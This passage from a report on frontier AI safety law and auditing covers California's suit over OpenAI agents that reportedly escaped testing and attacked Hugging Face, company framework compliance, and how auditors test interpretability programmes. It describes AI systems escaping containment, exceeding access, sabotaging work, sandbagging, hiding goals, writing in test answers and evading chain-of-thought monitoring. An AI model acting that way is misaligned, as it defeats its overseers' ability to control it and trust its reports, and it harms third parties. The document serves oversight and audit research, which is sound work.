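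The lack of any reported death or injury is the more convincing reason. The exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED's description suggests. It covers models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke that deception, but OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking. If the models deceived OpenAI's monitors on their way out, a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

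OpenAI had a duty to follow its framework even if it had no duty to report the incident. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Saying "the law did not cover the hack" is therefore fair as a description of the reporting rule but too broad for the whole act.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. He told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. Pho reports that by September Wiener was calling Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

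### California's investigation and lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in September. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. His opening summary of the case does not mention SB 53 either. The act could still support the case. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) notes that the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unfair, unlawful, or fraudulent" practices. A breach of another statute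 can count as the unlawful practice.

Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he does not need to show a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and he can ask for more than fines. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The older laws' fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to equal a single maximum fine under SB 53.

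The case is in substance close to a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, he also accuses OpenAI of failing to implement the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for.

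OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both points may be true, but neither addresses the allegation about monitoring before the attack, which no court has ruled on.

In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, even an official with subpoena power has had trouble finding out what happened in most of these incidents.

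Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, but they can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four organisations did so on 12 November in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. The complaint's opening examples include an OpenAI agent that gained access to an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

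### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The evidence on other developers is thinner. Much of it comes from Gallagher, and therefore from the Midas Project again.

In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

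A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update, which would mean the public used it for seven days without a report. This is plausible but unproven. Longer reasoning can raise a score without any change to the underlying model, so the comparison with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro probably exaggerates what was new. Still, a rise of 53 points looks like "a material increase in performance" whichever model produced it, and Google's later statement suggests that the company saw a reason to test again.

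xAI's case is clearer, but it dates from 2025, before SB 53 applied. In August of that year, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own than in one that only chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may be a coincidence, but a score just inside a company's own limit is a good reason to ask how it prepared for the test.

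Gallagher does not examine Meta, so its absence from her list is not evidence that it complied. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED. Weakening a promise is different from breaking one, and SB 53 allows it if the company publishes and justifies the change.

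Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because a count of known incidents would make the more open companies look worse. When KQED published its story in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had better sandboxes, or they may have had escapes they didn't disclose.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, but METR reviewed it and concluded in November that it had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for such acceleration, it cited its expectations and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

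Anthropic may have had good reasons to raise its expectations between August and November, or its August estimate may have been too low from the start. METR's criticism at least partly supports the second explanation. METR also had access to internal data that month for a separate assessment, but a reader with only the August report would have had little to check it against.

The understatement probably did not break the law. The risk report is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to it. Anthropic could then rely on the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, since an estimate can be wrong without being dishonest. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published its report would have found no problem.

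Companies also have an incentive to err in this direction. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and less than nine months later it declared that it had met a threshold. One would expect this if the pressure had eased, but the declaration also now commits Anthropic to less.

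Gallagher makes a related criticism of Anthropic's legal framework. She thinks an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

### Which failures show up in published documents

Missing items are the easiest failures to spot. The Midas Project needed only OpenAI's framework and system cards to notice that there were no tiers. Numerical limits are also easy to check, since anyone can compare xAI's score of 71.9% with its limit of 50%. Errors of judgement are harder to see. OpenAI published its conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to need more safeguards, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the company's indirect tests supported it. The weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring became public only after its agents attacked another company that was monitoring its own servers.

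Failures in interpretability work would mostly be of the hidden kind. Suppose a developer promises to run a probe for deception on each model before release and to let the result inform its decision. The promise could fail in several ways:

| What went wrong | What the model report might show |
|---|---|
| The team skipped the study | No result, although a summary could also omit a study that took place |
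| The team studied an earlier version of the model | A normal result, unless the report identifies the version |
| The probe had missed most deceptive models in trials | A reassuring result, unless the developer published the trials |
| Managers chose the release date before seeing the result and would not have moved it | A normal result, with nothing about the decision |

Outsiders could not repeat the work either. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its honesty on a benchmark like MASK, but running a probe requires access to its activations, which developers of closed models rarely share. Researchers can study open-weight models, but this does not show what the developer did before release.

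An accident would not necessarily expose the failure. Hugging Face's logs could show which files the agents opened, but not whether a probe inside OpenAI would have raised an alarm or whether anyone would have acted on it.

Developers have also made few promises about interpretability. OpenAI's legal framework contains none, and Anthropic has retired the voluntary goal that gave its own promise most of its detail. A developer could therefore stop interpretability work altogether without contradicting its legal framework. If it falsely claimed to have done a study, outsiders would probably find out only from an employee or an investigator with access to the company's records.

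## What evidence separates a working programme from a paper one?

An investigator with access to a developer's records still has to judge whether they show a working programme. A developer that promised to run a deception probe before every release could have a written procedure, signed reports on its last six models and a folder of charts even if nobody had ever acted on a result. Better evidence is something a working programme produces routinely but a paper one would struggle to produce.

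### Design and operation

Financial auditors assess separately whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. A control is any step a company takes to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' financial controls, a control is effectively designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. To judge its operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether people actually carry it out that way and have the necessary competence and authority.

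The design question is whether the deception probe would catch a deceptive model if staff ran it exactly as written. The operating question is whether staff ran it on the released version before the release decision, and whether the person who read the alarms could delay the release. A probe can pass on one and fail on the other, for example when staff faithfully run a probe that misses most deceptive models. The design question takes much more work to answer for probes than for payments, because an auditor already knows that a second signature makes theft harder but has no comparable knowledge about probes.

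The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. An interpretability team of two people with hardly any computing budget could have an excellent procedure and still fail the second test for lack of resources.

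The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff about it, watching them carry it out, inspecting the documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. Tests that cover a longer period give more evidence, and auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works, but a few lapses do not necessarily make it ineffective. The seriousness of a lapse depends on the harm it could have allowed, so a developer could not excuse a skipped test by pointing out that the model turned out to be fine.

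*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) sorts the available evidence into four tiers:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and published reports. These show who is supposed to do what. They are cheap and safe to share but reveal little about daily practice.
- **Procedural:** process documents, internal reports and approval emails. These show that a procedure exists and sometimes that staff followed it, but not what they thought of it.
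- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs. These can uncover habits that nobody has written down.
- **Technical:** evaluation results, system logs and access to the model. These let a reviewer test a claim directly, but sharing them carries the greatest security risk.

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so they miss nearly everything below the first tier. A walkthrough would reveal much more. In a walkthrough, a financial auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts, using the same documents as the staff and questioning them along the way. An auditor of the probe could similarly follow one alarm from the model's answer to the person who read it and on to the release meeting. Finding that the trail stopped at a folder nobody opened would be better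 evidence of how the programme works than six signed reports.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an auditor

Evidence is weak if working and paper programmes are about equally likely to have it. Let *r* be the share of working programmes that can produce a certain record, and *p* the share of paper programmes that can. If the auditor starts at even odds, finding the record changes the probability that the programme is real to

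r / (r + p)

and finding that it is missing changes the probability to

(1 − r) / [(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The table applies these formulas to two records, with invented figures:

| Record | Working programmes that have it | Paper programmes that have it | Chance the programme is real if found | Chance if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy document on studying internals | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
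| A release decision changed by an internals finding | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

A policy document gives an auditor little evidence that a programme is working, because almost every company has one. It is still worth asking for, since a company without one is probably not running a serious programme. A decision that changed because of the programme's work is much stronger evidence, but the absence of one proves little. The models a good team studied might have had no serious faults, or its work might only have confirmed what ordinary tests had already found.

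If a legislature required one changed decision a year, companies would have a reason to stage them. Finding a record of one would raise the probability that a programme works from 50% to only 67% if the share of paper programmes with such a record rose from 5% to 20%. Auditors also need to be careful about adding up records, because a policy, a procedure and a training certificate that one compliance manager produced in one afternoon count for little more than the policy alone.

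### Dated plans

Researchers who choose their test after seeing the data can usually find a reassuring result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology studies with 71 registered reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect their data. Of the ordinary studies, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to make an auditor wary of a developer whose studies always succeed.

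A useful plan for the probe would specify the model version, the prompts, the score that counts as an alarm and the result that would delay a release. If the developer sets all this beforehand, it can't raise the alarm threshold after seeing too many alarms. But the plan alone does not show that anyone carried it out.

A company could backdate a plan, or write five and keep the one that fits the result. Sending each plan to an outsider on the day it is written would prevent backdating. The company could keep the contents secret by sending only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. It could still run the test informally first and then write a plan it knows it can meet. An auditor would have to compare the plan's date with the computing logs to catch this.

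### Logs and staff time

Computing logs and payroll records are good evidence that work took place. The logs record which programs ran, on which model and when, and the payroll records show how many people worked on the study. Fabricating a year of these records would take a lot of work, because they would have to match the billing system, the code history and other teams' logs.

Records that safety work took place are poor evidence that it mattered. The company that never read its probe's 112 alarms would still have flawless logs of the probe running. A manager can also book ordinary product research as safety work, especially when the same people do both. Records of who opened the alarms and how long they spent on them would be more informative. Activity throughout the year is also more convincing than activity that begins three weeks before the audit.

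### Negative results

Most research ideas fail, including many in interpretability, so a working programme should have plenty of studies in which a tool found nothing, gave a false alarm or did no better than asking the model a question. A paper programme has little reason to produce such studies, since it exists to publish something reassuring. Anthropic stopped a routine check on its training data after the check found nothing new, and an auditor would hope to see records of decisions like this.

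Once auditors start asking for failures, however, a company can easily run a few studies that nobody expected to work, or keep the harmless failures and delete the embarrassing ones. Comparing the results with the dated plans makes this harder. If a team filed 40 plans and can produce only 25 results, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 15. The reasons may be innocent, such as a researcher leaving or a model being cancelled, but somebody should be able to give them.

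### Repeating a sample of the analyses

Re-performing a control is the strongest test in the PCAOB's ranking, and it suits interpretability well because most of the work is code and data. The auditor chooses some of the company's analyses at random, and an outsider repeats them to see whether the results match. The selection must be random because any company can prepare one good example in advance.

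Suppose a developer carried out 50 analyses and five of the reported results are false. An auditor who selects five analyses at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one with a false result, and an auditor who selects ten has a 69% chance. A small sample can therefore miss a problem, but a developer that doesn't know which analyses the auditor will choose takes a considerable risk by inventing any results.

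A successful repeat shows that the company reported what its code produced, but not that the analysis was any good. Someone could repeat the scores that Korznikov and colleagues obtained from partly random autoencoders and learn nothing about the model. The outsider should therefore also change part of the analysis, for example by running the probe on a model known to be harmless or replacing a key part with random values. If the "deception" score stays the same, it probably has little to do with deception. The company could also supply activations from an older model that gave better results, so the outsider should ideally extract the activations from the released version.

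### Records of a changed decision

A convincing record would connect a dated result to a message from the researcher, the minutes of a release meeting, a change to the model and a second test. This would show that somebody with authority took the finding seriously. A company could still fake the connection. It might have delayed the launch because of a chip shortage and credited the result afterwards, or made a trivial change just for the record. An auditor can test for the first by checking whether sales staff knew about the delay before the researchers had their result.

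The company may not have needed to look inside the model at all. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which researchers used plain-language descriptions of activations to explain strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In all four cases, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

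If the company found and repaired the faulty data, its programme worked, whichever clue came first. But the record would be weak evidence that interpretability helped. To judge that, an auditor could ask whether the team had written down its guesses before using the interpretability tool.

A decision that a finding did not change can also be good evidence of a working programme, because a paper programme seldom produces a finding serious enough for anyone to overrule. Suppose the probe raised 30 alarms and the release committee read them, decided that 28 were false, explained why the other two did not justify a delay, and recorded one member's objection. The committee may have been wrong, but it clearly used the result.

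### Staff who disagreed

Interviews are weak evidence that a control works, but they can reveal things nobody wrote down. The most useful people to interview are often those who lost an argument, such as a researcher who wanted another week of tests or one who asked to leave the team. An auditor could ask several people separately when a study of a model's internals last changed a decision. If they all describe the same event and the records support them, it probably happened. If nobody remembers any disagreement about a result, probably nobody relied on the results, because findings in this field are rarely clear enough to satisfy everyone.

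METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an attempt to check a company's answers against its employees' accounts. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing the review, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound because employees who have not seen the company's answers cannot simply repeat them.

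Follow-up questions mattered more. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had only filed the checklist would have missed this, though nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic answered dishonestly. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists answers to more than two dozen further questions among its evidence.

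A company can spoil interviews by choosing the interviewees or coaching them. Even when it does neither, staff may censor themselves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists several reasons: they may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about confidentiality agreements, or expect to earn more if the model is released. Anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear statement of what employees may disclose would help. Dissenters can be wrong or bear a grudge, so the auditor should check their accounts against the records too.

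### Testing the team with planted behaviours

All this evidence concerns whether people did the work and used it. A company could have all of it and still rely on tools that cannot find a hidden behaviour. Planted-behaviour tests address that problem because somebody knows which behaviour was planted and can check whether the tools find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue and conceal the goal of pleasing reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. They instilled the goal partly by training the model on invented documents about those judges' biases. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report, and sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped.

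That result shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a concealed goal, but it comes from only four teams and one model, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the teams. The game also included no harmless models, so it could not test whether a team would wrongly accuse one. Human teams cannot repeat the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built automated investigators that can repeat a test many times. One of them uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

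Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with habits that might look suspicious. Another team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes. It correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

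The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, when coin flips would average 2.5. The probes had correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. A developer might therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing whether its model had been doing it. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

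Anthropic had more success with a test of its own pre-release audit, although the targets were easier. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work in ways such as deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher then reviewed the results within a two-hour limit and classified all five models correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs.

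The automated agent alone would have exposed only one of the saboteurs. It recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but left them out of its overall report, and their average scores looked much like those of the benign models. The researcher found them by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores. This illustrates operating effectiveness, because the same audit would have missed two saboteurs if the researcher had read only the summary. The case is not evidence for interpretability, since the researcher worked from the models' behaviour.

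*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al.) found a similar gap between having evidence and using it. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator identified one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The tool displayed features about the format of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not discover the cheating. An auditor who confirms only that a team has a good tool therefore has little evidence that the team uses it well.

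### Scoring a test

Suppose outsiders give a company's team 20 models, 10 of them with planted behaviours. The team flags nine models and is right about eight. It has caught 80% of the models with planted behaviours and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

Could it have been lucky? Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the team had flagged nine models at random, its chance of being right about at least eight would be

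[C(10, 8) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 9) × C(10, 0)] / C(20, 9) = 460 / 167,960 ≈ 0.3%

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, provided the team took the test only once. If it had tried 50 useless versions of its tool, each flagging nine models at random, the chance of at least one getting such a score would have been about 13%. A dated plan that names the version before the test rules this out.

The score is still imprecise. With ten planted models, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the team might miss more than half of such models in the long run. The team would need many more test models to narrow the range.

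The share of planted models in the test also affects how often a flag is right. If one in 20 of the models a team meets in practice has a hidden behaviour, the team would correctly flag 40 of every 1,000 models and wrongly flag 95. Only 30% of its flags would be right, compared with 89% in the test. A flag would justify further investigation, but not withholding a model.

### Why success may not carry over to natural behaviours

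METR was not very impressed when Anthropic cited planted-behaviour tests as evidence that its audits worked. METR wrote in its review that it was unsurprising that auditors could catch behaviours so broad, common and easily triggered, especially with access to the training data. It mainly doubted whether the audits would catch rare or sophisticated misalignment, about which the tests provided little evidence.

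The method researchers use to plant a behaviour also greatly affects how hard the behaviour is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and tried to make each quirk appear equally often under every method. If the method made no difference, tools for reading activations should have worked about equally well on every version of a quirk.

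The models that acquired their quirk during a realistic reconstruction of ordinary training were often among the hardest to interpret. Another group learned its quirks by imitating the answers of a model that already had them. An AI investigator that questioned a tool about activations identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in this group, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly.

The tools also generally did best when they could compare a quirky model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, but a real audit may not have such a version. Kane and colleagues tried to do without one by testing whether each of their five models would learn its own hidden behaviour faster than the other four behaviours. This worked for four models. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was to do only part of a task, and none of the five models learned that easily from the examples.

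Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why natural behaviour might be harder to explain than planted behaviour. Planted behaviour often leaves traces in the activations that don't come from the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for an active concept that the conversation never mentions. A natural mistake, such as Gemma's misreading of a function, usually has its cause in the conversation itself, so the investigator has no such concept to look for.

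Deliberately trained hidden behaviours could also be harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that reasons its way to sandbagging, because the second might reveal the sandbagging in its chain of thought. Nobody has a representative collection of natural hidden behaviours that would settle this, because a behaviour is no longer hidden once someone has found it.

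A planted-behaviour test is therefore most useful as a minimum requirement. A team that cannot find broad, common behaviours under favourable conditions should not reassure the public about subtle ones, but a serious and competent team may still fail a very hard test, as the sandbagging game shows. The test is fairest when outsiders prepare the models, plant the behaviours in several different ways, include some models with no planted behaviour, and do not reveal how many of each kind there are.

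An auditor can get some evidence on natural behaviours by waiting until six months after a release, when users and researchers will have reported faults that nobody planted. The auditor can list the serious ones and check which of them the developer's team had on file before the release, and whether it had found any by studying the model's internals. This check covers only faults that came to light, so it can't measure how well the team finds behaviours that stay hidden. But the company can't choose in advance which faults will be checked, and if it deposited its findings with an outsider before the release, it can't add to them later.

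## Who can audit, and with what access?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether a developer follows its frontier framework, but the developer will decide how much it commits to in that framework. Until then, outsiders other than officials with subpoenas can see a developer's internal records mainly when the developer invites them to, as Anthropic did with METR in the summer of 2026.

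### The Illinois audit

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's act starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It does not need AI safety specialists on its permanent staff if it has experience hiring them as contractors. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

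Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule also excludes a firm that earns ten times its audit fee by advising the same developer on tax.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

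The auditor then writes a report explaining whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describing any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must describe its methods and the kinds of information it saw, disclose conflicts of interest, and have the lead auditor sign the report.

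Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

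### Adherence or adequacy?

Under the text of the Illinois act, the audit covers only the section on the framework, the model report, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. It does not cover the rules on incident reports and whistleblowers, which are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the act's obligations in general.

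Under that section, the auditor mostly compares what the developer did with what it wrote. The developer must review the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. The auditor can check that this review took place, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer reached the right answer. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) predicts that such audits will involve verifying the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. A thorough auditor might do so, but a developer could object that the act does not require it.

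An auditor should therefore report a deviation if staff skip a promised deception probe once, but not if they run the promised probe before every release and it is useless. Assessing internal controls does not obviously change this, because that assessment covers how the developer makes sure that staff carry out the framework.

The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a better way to assess the quality of the work, because judging a published claim about what the probe found requires knowing how many deceptive models the probe misses. If the developer makes no such claims or promises, the auditor has almost nothing to test.

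An auditor would need the model's activations to rerun the probe. These might count as "materials", but the references to copying and note-taking suggest the drafters were thinking of documents, and the developer could argue that its logs are enough. The clause does not mention staff interviews either.

METR's May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report was an audit of adequacy. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. An auditor checking only adherence could have stopped after confirming that Anthropic had published the report it promised.

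### California's auditor laws

California regulates AI auditors without requiring audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing ways to measure them. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

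A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft defined an audit to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Verification organisations can still do more, because the act does not require them to perform compliance audits. For example, a developer could hire one to judge whether its probe works.

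An AI developer might commission an audit to prepare for a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, a court can treat an audit performed under a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. The agency must consult working groups on these standards, and the groups include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the subject best, but they have an interest in standards their employers already meet.

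The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence standards, and anyone can report misconduct to the agency. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final version mentions no waiting period.

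The first Illinois audits will probably begin before this register opens. More laws may follow. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Levels of assurance

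Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, a reviewer questions managers, looks for odd movements in the figures, and reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, an auditor also tests the records, perhaps by asking customers to confirm a sample of invoices, and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because an audit can miss a skilled fraud.

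For a deception probe, a limited assurance conclusion might read "We saw nothing to suggest that staff skipped the probe", while a reasonable assurance conclusion might read "Staff ran the probe before every release." Illinois does not specify a level, but it asks for a statement on whether the developer complied, which points towards reasonable assurance.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to AI companies and propose four levels. In the table below, grey-box access means access between black-box and white-box.

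| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought and the option of switching safety filters off | Organisation chart, written statements, key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use | Internal safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
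| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. In the case of the developer that never read its probe's 112 alarms, the company would tell a first-level auditor that staff review alarms, and the auditor would largely have to believe it. A second-level auditor could pick ten alarms, ask what happened to each, and probably discover the problem, unless the company had forged the records. A third-level auditor would follow the release decision as managers made it. A fourth-level auditor would assume the company might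 have altered its logs and check them against evidence that is hard to fake.

The auditor does comprehensive interpretability research only at the third level. A second-level auditor can still use some access to model internals to look for sandbagging, and repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations. That should be enough to check most promises a developer might make about a probe, if the sample includes the probe.

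Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. The Illinois clause gives the auditor access to documents similar to those at the second level, but it guarantees none of that level's access to models.

An audit at any level can also examine the wrong version of a model. A company may have dozens, including some with fewer safeguards that only its own staff use. An auditor could correctly conclude that the probe works on the public version while the riskiest version runs unmonitored inside the company.

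### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outsider can learn a lot with a company's cooperation, but that the public may see little of it. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A study of the models' internals would address a different question, whether anyone understands the models, but it would raise the same problems of access and secrecy.

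From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a team inside Anthropic equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

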